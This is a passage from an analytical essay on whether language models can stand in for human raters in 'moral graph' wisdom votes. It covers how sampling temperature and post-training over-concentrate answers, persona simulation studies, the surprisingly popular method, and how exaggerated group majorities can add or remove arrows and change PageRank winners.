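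p′ = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible word, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. A temperature of 0 is a special case in which the model always picks the most likely word.

| Temperature | Model that assigns 60/40 | Model that assigns 92/8 |
|---|---|---|
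| 0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 92/8 |
| 2 | 55/45 | 77/23 |

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a model give its most likely answer more often. This can't explain why GPT-5.4's answers varied much less than people's in the Singapore survey, because Lam and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1.

Raising the temperature doesn't fix an overconfident model either. The 92/8 model would need a temperature of about 6 to give 60/40, but OpenAI's limit is 2. A temperature of 6 would also turn a genuine 99/1 consensus into 68/32, showing substantial disagreement where there is hardly any.

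### Training on people's preferences

After pretraining, developers put a model through *post-training* to make it a useful assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. In preference training, people or other models then compare replies to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Many methods aim for the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result is:

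new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The rewards come from the raters' choices. Under the usual assumptions, if 60 per cent of raters prefer a "yes" reply to a "no" reply, the reward for "yes" is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the model also started at 60/40, matching the split in its training text, it would end at 69/31 with β at 1. With β at 0.1, it would end at about 99/1, and the minority answer would almost disappear.

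This makes sense if one reply is better and the 40 per cent made a mistake, since a user would want the better reply every time. It makes much less sense if the raters disagree about values, but the formula is the same in both cases.

Raters may also favour familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, with typicality measured by how probable a base model found the text. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Among replies of equal true quality, the formula then becomes:

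new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

The effect is the same as lowering the temperature. If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2, and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31 even with the temperature setting unchanged.

The ratings establish only an association between typical text and higher scores, because typical text may also be clearer or better organised, and a score for correctness would miss those differences. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that a preference for typical text would sharpen the distribution, but its derivation assumes that training reaches its mathematical optimum. The measured weights alone don't determine the size of the effect in a real model, which also depends on β and the scale of the ratings.

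### Base models and assistants compared

If post-training is the cause, a base model and the assistant built from it should behave differently. Lyman and colleagues (*Sociological Methods & Research*) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In their first study, each prompt described someone with an identity and an attitude toward a group, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. GPT-4o classified the 5,400 replies.

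Post-training mostly removed negative opinions from the models' replies. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies contained something negative, compared with about 9 per cent of the post-trained models' replies. The base models gave opinions consistent with the stated attitude nearly 80 per cent of the time, almost 20 percentage points more often than the post-trained models. The two versions behaved much more similarly when the person in the prompt liked the group.

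In the second study, the models simulated 1,322 Americans who had listed four words to describe each party. The base models' words were too negative, and post-training overcorrected this. It also made the words less extreme, which moved them further from the human answers. But post-training made the words more like the human answers in how often they referred to social groups and, in most cases, in how easily GPT-4o could guess the simulated person's party. Lyman and colleagues therefore don't recommend either kind of model for every purpose.

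Each pair of models shares the same pretraining, so comparing them gives better evidence of cause than comparing unrelated models. The evidence is still imperfect because the post-trained versions needed extra instructions in the prompt, and the studies measured tone and consistency, not the spread of answers. The studies suggest that if post-training makes a model reluctant to disapprove, the model might too readily vote that the person in a story became wiser. Nobody seems to have tested this.

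In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied models' replies were after each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters and published training data. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 replies and calculated how much these differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

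| Version | Imitating example replies | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Both assistants lost more variety through imitation than through preference training, so typicality bias can't be the main cause here. Think's example replies came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A model that imitates uniform answers will learn to give uniform answers too. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety, which was worse than average.

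Think's replies said nearly the same thing in varied words, so someone skimming them could easily overlook the loss of variety in their content. Switching off its reasoning made its replies less accurate but no more varied. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the loss varies with the training data, not that the data causes it, because they didn't change the data independently of everything else. For example, Instruct's training began from the version of Think that had finished its imitation stage.

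### Describing a split and producing one

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether a model can match a distribution of answers stated in the prompt. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and ran the prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls.

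The probabilities behind these answers were extremely lopsided. In the 70/30 task, the odds in favour of A were more than two million to one, and it would have taken a temperature of about 17 to bring them down to 70/30.

Jang and colleagues tested whether training caused this by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the target. With two options, this equals the gap in the study of Reddit dilemmas. Over five targets, the average error was about 0.20 for each of three base models, but 0.34 for the tuned version of Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen. According to public descriptions, the tuned Mistral had learned from example replies but not from human preference ratings, so the problem can arise without them.

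The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which may have exaggerated the difference. A further experiment avoided this problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers calculated how instruction tuning had changed Qwen2.5's weights, then added different proportions of that change to the base model. The error was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that instruction tuning causes over-concentration, because the researchers altered the model directly.

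Training in general does not cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra words of ordinary pretraining, much of it computer code, had an error of only 0.168. But these comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they don't separate the effects of example replies, preference ratings and later training stages.

Jang and colleagues then turned to real opinions, using 100 five-option questions from Pew surveys. They had GPT-4o answer as 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. To measure how much answers varied, they ran 100 pairs of persona and question 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of these pairs, and gave one answer more than 90 per cent of the time in 80. If a persona had a 60 per cent chance of giving one answer and a 40 per cent chance of giving another, it would give 50 identical answers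 about once in 120 billion attempts.

A real person who answered the same question 50 times would mostly repeat herself, so repetition alone is not an error. But a persona represents everybody who fits its description, and those people disagree. Pooling one answer from each persona gave an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, while a perfect simulator drawing 100 answers would miss by less than 0.1. Basing the personas on people who had answered each question did not help; the error was 0.48.

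When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to state the percentages for the whole population in a single reply, with no personas, the error fell to 0.22. They think instruction tuning leaves a model's knowledge of the distribution intact and damages only its ability to produce it one answer at a time.

The artificial tasks are weak support for this view. GPT-4o described those splits almost perfectly, but the prompt had already stated the percentages, so the model only had to repeat them. The Pew results are better evidence because the prompts didn't contain the answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* also supports this view, with evidence from inside the model. It finds knowledge of opinions in the middle layers and traces the mismatch with the output to the final step, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. Still, an error of 0.22 means that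 the model put more than a fifth of the answers under the wrong options, so the surviving knowledge is far from complete.

### Rewording the question

For applications that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues propose *Prompt-Perturbed Argyle*, named after the original silicon sampling paper's lead author. Each call randomly varies the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which gives 36 possible combinations without adding calls. The average error on the Pew questions fell by 21 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.36.

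Varying the option order and phrasing produced nearly all of the improvement. Changes to spacing and punctuation did almost nothing, and on a subset of 13 questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 produced only about 15 per cent of the full method's improvement. Differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise. On questions where both could be compared, the simulated gap between the parties was in the right direction 76 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent.

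The method helps least on questions about values with widely spread human answers, which is where a moral graph would most need it. On these questions, the error fell by only 11 per cent, from 0.504 to 0.448. A separate test on three open models included eight questions with two options, the format closest to a yes-or-no wisdom vote. The error fell slightly for Llama, from 0.177 to 0.158, but rose from 0.150 to 0.222 for Qwen2.5 and barely changed for Qwen3. Eight questions are too few to settle whether the method works for this format, but the results give little reason to expect that it does.

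Newer models differ widely in how randomly they answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 as its random number in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's most common number, 73, came up only 11 per cent of the time, and in the 70/30 task it gave its most common answer 77 per cent of the time. Yet when GPT-5.4 answered as Singaporeans, its answers had only about a quarter of the human spread. A model can evidently get better at producing random answers while its personas still agree with each other too much.

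### What a short description leaves out

The personas may cause part of the remaining problem. If a persona consists of six facts and each can take five values, there are 15,625 possible descriptions. With roughly 260 million American adults, each description would fit more than 16,000 people on average. Those people won't all agree on whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them is answering.

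A model could deal with this by inventing a different person each time. In one call, the 58-year-old violin teacher might have a son who gave up the cello after years of forced practice, and in another she might owe her career to a strict father. Her answers would then vary from call to call, as they should. Or the model could answer as the typical violin teacher and give the same answer every time. GPT-4o's answers never changed for 57 of the pairs, which looks much more like the second approach.

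Other evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-3 had the most trouble with pure independents, whose descriptions contained less information about their vote. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared the policy opinions of 18 role-playing models with a large American election survey. The results were weak for subgroups and severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. If a description settled a persona's opinion, rewording the prompt would rarely change it. Prompt-Perturbed Argyle's success depends on the same sensitivity, although Jang and colleagues say they don't know why changing the order of the options changes the answer.

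A direct test would describe the same real people in increasing detail and check whether the simulated answers become as varied as their real ones. Matching the personas to Pew's respondents didn't test this, because every description still contained the same six types of fact. Extra detail could also make the answers less accurate, as it did when models exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialisms and their opinions.

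### Votes in the model's own voice

When a model judges the curiosity story as itself, it has no persona to fill in, so a thin description can't distort its vote. If the researcher wants a single verdict, it also doesn't matter that the model is bad at producing a 60/40 split. A low temperature even helps, because at a temperature of 1 a model that assigns 60/40 odds to two verdicts would give the less likely one in two runs out of five. These features are a problem only if she counts 100 repeated verdicts as 100 votes or treats the model's certainty as a measure of human agreement.

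Uneven training text and post-training also affect the judgments a model gives in its own voice, because they help determine which verdict it favours. If most of its training text praises curiosity, or if post-training has made it less likely to disapprove of anyone's personal growth, it may answer yes for reasons unrelated to the two values.

All these causes can compound in a simulated sample. If the training text is split 60/40, post-training squares the probabilities, and the researcher uses a temperature of 0.5, the simulated answers will split about 84/16.

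## When a model calls a value wiser, is it reporting what most people think?

A simulated sample that turns a 60/40 split into 84/16 exaggerates how common the majority answer is. That answer could still be a sound judgment if the model bases it on the two values and not on how many people hold them. The studies of surveys and moral dilemmas can't show whether it does, because they didn't ask for wisdom votes. The research on common sense and moral advice comes closer, but it doesn't compare a model's votes with people's on the same pairs of values cards, so any conclusion about wisdom votes has to be inferred from related evidence.

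### One pair of values, three questions

A parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, and a rater has to choose between firmness and curiosity as the guide for a chatbot's reply. She could be answering any of these questions:

1. Which value is wiser here?
2. Which value would most people call wiser?
3. Which value do most people hold, in the sense that they choose by it?

People often admire a value they don't live by. A tired father may insist on homework at nine in the evening and still say, if asked, that parents who find out what interests their child are wiser. If most parents are like him, most practice firmness but call curiosity wiser. Their judgment could also be wrong, for example because curiosity makes a more appealing story.

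| Most people hold | Most people would call wiser | Actually wiser | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness | Firmness | Firmness | All three answers coincide |
| Firmness | Curiosity | Curiosity | People recognise something better than what they practise |
| Firmness | Curiosity | Firmness | An attractive story has misled the voters |
| Firmness | Firmness | Curiosity | A minority insight has failed to persuade outsiders |

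A moral graph is worth the effort only if the case in the second row is fairly common. Otherwise the organisers could skip the stories and count how many people hold each value. People do seem somewhat able to judge the group's verdict separately from their own value. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89 per cent of participants thought the final graph fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. But that figure measures satisfaction with the procedure, and participants could think the graph fair without changing their minds about which value is wisest.

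Neither a simulated rater nor a model judging in its own voice is meant to report which value most people hold. Each pair has only two cards, so no single pair can separate all three questions. Pairs like the one in the second row reveal a rater that follows popularity. Only the pairs in the last two rows could separate wisdom from the vote, and nobody has correct answers to check those against.

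### Asking a model for its own view and for other people's

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* put a similar pair of questions to 35 models and 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States. For each of 4,407 short statements, ranging from "A ball is round" to "No one religion is the right path", the researchers asked "Do you agree with this statement?" and whether most people would agree with it. They asked models the two questions in separate chats so that the first answer could not influence the second. Online raters classed 3,191 of the statements as normative, a broad category covering values, conventions and judgments.

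The models' two answers differed in only about 10 per cent of cases. Most of these cases involved aphorisms, but the 25 statements on which the most models gave two different answers also include some on religion and politics. Fourteen of the 35 models did so on whether no one religion is the right path, and 14 did so on support for abortion rights. Fifteen did so on "Live your life as though your every act were to become a universal law", which is close to a principle of Kant's. A model can therefore separate its own verdict from its forecast, and some models do so on contested questions, where the difference matters most for a moral graph.

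GPT-5, the newest model in the study, agreed with the human majority on 71.9 per cent of the statements and predicted the majority's answer correctly on 79.6 per cent. Its own answer therefore differed from its prediction on at least 7.7 per cent of the statements, or about 340.

GPT-5's own answer went against the majority on 28.1 per cent of the statements, so it was not simply repeating what these people thought. But many of these disagreements look like mistakes about what the majority thought. If GPT-5's own answer differed from its prediction of the majority's answer at the average rate of 10 per cent, it disagreed with most people and predicted that disagreement on about 9 per cent of the statements. On another 19 per cent, it disagreed with most people but predicted that they would share its answer. Some of that 19 per cent must be noise, because each statement had only about 23 human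 ratings, and the majority on a close question could easily have gone the other way. Even so, disagreeing with the majority is poor evidence of independent judgment if the model predicted that the majority would agree with it.

The main article doesn't report how often people gave different answers to the two questions, but its examples set a minimum. Of 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought that most others would, so at least two (9 per cent) answered differently. For a statement that accountants are good at mathematics and logic, the figures were 89 and 100 per cent, so at least 11 per cent did. The true rates could be higher, because people who differ in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Two examples can't establish an average, but they give no reason to think that people's two answers differ much less often than models' do.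 On a score that combines agreeing with the majority and predicting it, the median person reached 79.4 per cent and GPT-5 reached 75.7 per cent.

### Why matching answers don't reveal a cause

When a model's verdict matches its forecast of what most people think, the forecast may have shaped the verdict, but the verdict could equally have shaped the forecast. People who endorse an answer tend to think it is more common than people who reject it do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out, following a paper by Dawes, that this can be rational. A person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population, and ignoring it would waste evidence.

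Both answers may also have a common source. In the 2017 paper's model, a person's belief doesn't affect her prediction, and each depends separately on her private evidence. For a language model, the common source would be its training text, which could raise the probability of both "curiosity is wiser" and "most people prefer curiosity" without either answer depending on the other. And sometimes the answer is so obvious that anyone who gives it will expect others to agree, as when the question is whether a ball is round.

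The reasons a model gives after voting may not be what produced the vote. In an appendix to the commonsense study, the researchers let GPT-4o continue after its one-word answer, and it produced fluent reasons for both yes and no on the same statement. In one reply, it answered "No" to the statement that we must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible, then wrote that it tended to agree. When GPT-4o had to explain first and answer afterwards, none of 100 samples ended in a no. A researcher collecting wisdom votes should at least ask for the reasons first.

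### How a rater can score 90 per cent by counting heads

Agreement with human votes is the usual test of a simulated rater, but it is weak evidence of whether the rater is judging wisdom or just picking the more popular value. Suppose people have voted on which value is wiser in each of 100 pairs, and the more popular value won in 90 of them. (Nobody has published the real proportion.) A rater that always picks the more popular value will agree with people on 90 pairs, and so, on average, will a rater that weighs the two values as people do but makes a random mistake one time in ten.

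| Rater | Agreement on the 90 pairs | Agreement on the 10 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the more popular value | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Weighs the cards, with 10 per cent random slips | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Follows popularity on the 90 and tosses a coin on the 10 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

The third rater gets the best score, although its answers provide no more information about wisdom than a popularity poll would. Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is (A − B)/(1 − B), where A is the observed agreement and B is the agreement expected from guessing. If the cards appear in random order, B is 0.5, and the rater that only follows popularity still scores 0.8, which most researchers would call excellent. The right comparison is with a popularity count, for which only the 10 pairs are informative.

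Ten pairs are too few, because a rater that tossed a coin would match people on eight or more of them about one time in 18. An experimenter would want perhaps 40 such pairs, on which a coin would match people 27 or more times only about one time in 50. If one pair in ten is informative, she would have to collect human votes on 400 pairs to find 40. At fifteen votes per pair and three votes per person, that would take 2,000 people, four times as many as the 2023 trial had.

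### An experiment with a false popularity figure

The experimenter combines the 40 pairs on which the popular value lost the vote with 40 on which it won, so that always picking the popular value would match the vote only 50 per cent of the time. To measure popularity, she asks a separate group which value they use when making choices, since people who have just read a story about one of the values may answer differently. She then asks the model each of the three questions in a fresh chat and varies the order of the cards.

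The informative pairs can show that a model departs from popular opinion, but not what its verdict depends on. To test that, the researcher changes only the popularity figure in the prompt. One version gives no figure, another gives the true one, say that 70 per cent of parents choose by firmness, and a third falsely puts it at 30 per cent. A fourth gives an irrelevant percentage, in case any number at all affects the answer.

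| What the verdict depends on | When the popular value lost the human vote | When the prompt gives a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | The model picks the popular value anyway | The verdict switches to the value that now seems popular |
| A forecast of the vote | The model sides with the voters | The verdict moves only as far as the forecast of the vote does |
| The content of the cards | The model may side with either | The popularity estimate changes and the verdict stays |

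*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) applied the same logic to a different question. Its prompts asked what percentage of people *think* others believe something, and specified that this was not the percentage who believe it themselves. They also included facts about each country, such as people's own willingness to support climate action. Swapping the countries' names or GDP figures made little difference to the results, but the willingness figure was important. This suggests that models can keep the two questions apart when instructed to, and that changing one fact at a time can show what a forecast depends on.

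If the model's verdict in the homework experiment changes with the figure it is shown, that isn't necessarily a fault. If thousands of parents have tried both approaches and most have settled on firmness, their choice is some evidence for it, and a sensible judge would take that into account. The experiment should therefore also show the same false figures to people, and tell them the truth afterwards, so that their answers can be compared with the model's. If people's support for firmness rises by 5 points and the model's by 40, popularity affects the model's verdict far more than theirs.

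A verdict that doesn't change is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned how popular firmness really is in training, and one false figure in a prompt may not override that. New values cards about unfamiliar situations would reduce this problem. The figure might also hint at what the user wants to hear. In the commonsense study, the researchers told three GPT models to answer independently and ignore what the researchers might want, and concluded that the models had probably not been guessing at their user's opinion. Adding the same instruction to half the prompts would test for such guessing here.

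### When an answer beats its predictions

Some methods try to find what only a minority of a crowd knows, without knowing who the experts are. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

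Suppose we apply the method to the dying father by asking 100 people which response is wiser. Sixty say to keep his hopes up, and 40 say to ask him how much he wants to know. The 60 have barely considered asking him and predict that 15 per cent will choose it. The 40 know the usual view as well as their own, and they predict 40 per cent. The average prediction is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 25 per cent. Asking him gets 40 per cent of the votes, 15 points more than predicted, so the method selects it even though most people chose the other answer.

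The paper's own example shows most clearly why an excess of actual over predicted votes can signal knowledge. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. In an idealised version of the problem, 95 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67 per cent would say yes if it were not. Everybody knows these two figures but not which case is real, so each person predicts a share between them. Those who vote yes predict that 86 per cent will say yes, and those who vote no predict 71 per cent. The actual share is 67 per cent, lower than either prediction, so "no" gets more votes than expected and is the correct answer.

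Votes and confidence alone can't show whether the majority is right. Prelec and colleagues construct a second question with the same votes and levels of confidence, but on which the majority is right. Only people's predictions of how others will vote distinguish the two questions. Over 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method using these predictions made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. On capitals the reduction was 48 per cent. The artwork questions are perhaps the closest to questions about wisdom. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once for each of them.

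The method needs a group of raters who have information that the others lack, and a hundred copies of one model include no such group. If the model chooses "ask him" in 8 of 100 samples and also predicts that 8 per cent of people will choose it, the excess is zero, whichever value is wiser, and more samples won't change this.

When a model's answers and predictions do differ, the difference may be misleading, which is worse than no signal. Instruction tuning can leave a model better at stating a distribution of opinions than at producing one. Such a model might correctly predict that 60 per cent of people will choose hope, then choose it itself in 92 of 100 samples. Hope's share would exceed the prediction by 32 points, and anyone using the method would conclude that the most common answer contains hidden knowledge, when the excess came from the model's training. How often this would happen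 with values is unknown. The commonsense results can't settle it, because the question there was whether most people would agree, not how many.

### Surprising popularity on moral questions

The method has limits with human voters as well. All the tests used questions whose answers somebody could look up, diagnose or price. Prelec and colleagues suggest that it also suits questions nobody can verify, such as artistic merit, though they prove only that it finds the best answer given the evidence people have. The proof assumes that a vote is evidence about some fact. Many moral votes may be such evidence, if people have learned from experience. Others express loyalty or taste, and if an answer then gets more votes than people predicted, this shows only that they underestimated the size of a group.

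Prejudice is the awkward case for this method. If people hide their contempt for a minority, 40 per cent may hold it in private while everybody predicts 25 per cent. These are the same numbers as in the example of the dying father, so the method would select the contemptuous view.

Religion could cause a more consistent error. The Computational Social Science Lab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, which presents human data from the project behind the commonsense statements, reports that people systematically overestimate others' beliefs on religious matters but are almost perfectly calibrated on technical ones. If the same error affected predictions about values cards, religious values would consistently get less support than predicted, and the method would count this against them however wise they were. This is a realistic concern because one of the three questions in the 2023 trial came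 from a Christian girl.

Very small minorities also can't be detected reliably in practice. Five carers among 100 voters might exceed a prediction of 2 per cent, but a 5 per cent share in a sample that size has a standard error of about 2 points, so the excess could easily be luck.

### The case for the model's own judgment

The majority is often right, so a model may agree with it for reasons other than its size, which has been the suspected cause so far. A minority may also be wrong, so a rater that favoured minorities as a rule would be as undiscerning as one that favoured majorities. For example, some parents believe that hitting a child who refuses to do his homework teaches him respect. A model that votes against them agrees with most people, but that agreement does not suggest copying. If 12 per cent of parents held this belief where people had predicted 5, the surprising excess would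 not be a reason to side with them.

Models may also draw on arguments that few people know, because training data contains reasons as well as opinions, and some of those reasons are not popular. A palliative nurse's essay on how to find out what a dying man wants to know may have had a few hundred readers. Hardly anyone in a sample of 500 Americans will have read it, but it may be in the training data. A model asked about the dying father could then raise a consideration that 95 of 100 people had missed, and its vote might be better than theirs because of it. This is the strongest reason to want a model's own-voice judgment.

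It is unclear whether current models do this with values. They would have to weigh an argument by how good it is, not by how many texts repeat it. GPT-5's departures from the majority on common sense show that a model can disagree with most people, but not that better arguments led it to do so. The experiment with reworded moral scenarios counts against the older models, some of which hardly responded when a small change of wording reversed the reason for a verdict. A useful variation on the popularity experiment would keep the figure fixed and change the reasons. For example, if the boy refuses to do his homework because he can't see the page, neither firmness nor an appeal to his curiosity will help much, so a rater that attends to reasons should be less sure of either.

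### When the public rates moral advice

The best-known support for this optimistic view comes from research on moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They also rated GPT-4o's advice more thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

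These are good results against a strong opponent, and they concern whole pieces of reasoned advice on difficult cases. They make it hard to argue that a model can only repeat slogans. Scientific American quotes a bolder claim from the preprint, that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also reports a warning from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to treat such findings with caution because the column's questions are difficult.

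The word "perceived" in the published title's "perceived expertise" matters because the public supplied the ratings. A high score means that people called the advice moral, so it shows what most people would call wiser, but not whether the advice was wiser than they could recognise. If Appiah saw something in a dilemma that most readers could not appreciate, his rating would be lower as a result.

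An earlier part of the research, which compared a GPT model with ordinary people, has the same ambiguity. The Decoder reports that raters agreed with the model's moral assessments slightly more often than with other people's. A model that always gave the most common verdict would also have this advantage. On a question that splits people 70 to 30, two people picked at random agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but someone who always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time. The finding is therefore consistent with both a wise judge whose views appeal widely and one that simply gives the majority's answer.

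Style is another possible explanation. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, points out that university undergraduates wrote the human texts, and argues that the language of the answers explains the preference.

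Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reduced this problem in the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions to compare its advice with his on 20 dilemmas from his column. According to Knowledge at Wharton, professionals such as ethics professors and clergy could not tell which advice was more useful. That is a respectable result for GPT-4, since Appiah is a leading ethicist. Random participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6 per cent of the time. The preference for the model was clearer among people with no special experience, which is a reason to be careful about using the public's taste as a measure of wisdom.

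Even a panel of ethicists would not provide agreed answers to check a model against, because ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed and could at best approximate one person's advice.

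The definition of a wiser value suggests a more modest check. A researcher could rewrite in plain language the model's argument for asking the dying father what he wants to know, then give it to people who had voted to keep his hopes up, including some who have since sat with a dying parent. If they no longer needed their old value a few months later, they would have learned something from the argument, whether or not it was a popular opinion to begin with.

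## What changes in a moral graph when models vote instead of people?

Many arrows would stay the same, because an arrow needs only a majority. If 60 of 100 people think the man who swapped his routines for curiosity became wiser, and 92 of 100 simulated raters agree, both groups draw the same arrow, though the simulated vote overstates how many people agree.

A false margin can still do harm. Klingefjord and colleagues leave a comparison out of the graph when people remain split, which they say happened about 4 per cent of the time. A chatbot trained on the graph can then use its own discretion. Simulated raters that seldom split would fill these gaps, giving the chatbot firm instructions on questions where people couldn't agree. It is more dangerous for a model to exaggerate the majority within each group separately, because this can reverse the overall result.

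### How a correct prediction for every group loses the vote

Suppose 500 people consider the son who asks what to tell his dying father, and vote on whether asking the father how much he wants to know is wiser than following the doctor's lead. In this invented example, 100 of the voters have nursed a dying relative, and 80 of them say yes. Of the other 400, 180 say yes. That makes 260 votes, or 52 per cent, so the moral graph includes the arrow.

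Now a model simulates the same 500 people. It has information on who has nursed a relative, and it correctly predicts that most of the experienced group will say yes and most of the others no. If it gives every persona the most common answer in that persona's group, all 100 experienced personas say yes and all 400 others say no. Support falls to 20 per cent and the arrow disappears. This removes the yes votes of the 180 people who had never nursed anyone but saw the point anyway, and a moral graph relies on such people for a minority's insight to win majority support.

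An electoral college works similarly, since a candidate who narrowly loses a large state gets nothing for the votes she won there. Milder exaggeration does less damage. The table applies the temperature formula to each group's split.

| What the model does to each group's split | Yes among the 100 | Yes among the 400 | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces it | 80 | 180 | 52% |
| Squares the probabilities | 94 | 160 | 51% |
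| Raises them to the fourth power | 100 | 124 | 45% |
| Gives only the modal answer | 100 | 0 | 20% |

The arrow barely stays in the graph when the probabilities are squared, and raising them to the fourth power removes it. A model's probabilities are raised to the fourth power if post-training squares them and the researcher then samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares them again.

A cruder simulation, in which the model gave the whole population's most common answer regardless of experience, would have produced 500 yes votes and got this arrow right. The result can flip only because of the detail about nursing, which a researcher would add to make experience count. Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers agreed with their fellow specialists far more than real philosophers do, which suggests that the risk is real.

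The same mechanism can also create an arrow that people rejected. If 165 of 300 parents and 40 of 200 teachers say yes, support is 41 per cent and there is no arrow. If every member is instead given their group's most common answer, all 300 parents count as yes and all 200 teachers as no, so support rises to 60 per cent and the arrow appears.

Nobody has measured how often either error would occur in a real graph. The frequency depends on how many votes are close and how far groups differ. In the 2023 trial, the organisers dropped hardly any candidate arrows because voters disagreed about them, so most of the others may have had majorities wide enough to withstand some distortion. But with about fifteen votes per arrow, it's hard to be sure.

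### How one lost arrow changes the winner

Losing a single arrow matters more than it might seem, because of the way the graph picks its wisest values. PageRank passes support along the arrows. Imagine a reader who starts at a random value. At each step, she follows an arrow to a wiser value with a probability of 0.85, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to any value at random. If no arrow leads onward, she always jumps. A value's score is the share of time she spends there in the long run. When every value has an outgoing arrow, the score is:

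score(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ score(u)/L(u)

N is the number of values, the sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. A value with no outgoing arrow splits its support equally among all N values. The usual setting is 0.85, but the trial's paper doesn't give the one it used.

Suppose people agree that following the doctor is wiser than keeping the father's hope up (A to B) or telling him everything (D to B), and that asking the father is wiser than following the doctor (B to C).

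| Value | Direct arrows to it | Score with all three arrows | Score without B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep his hope up | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| D: tell him everything | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| B: follow the doctor | 2 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| C: ask him | 1, or 0 without B to C | 0.41 | 0.18 |

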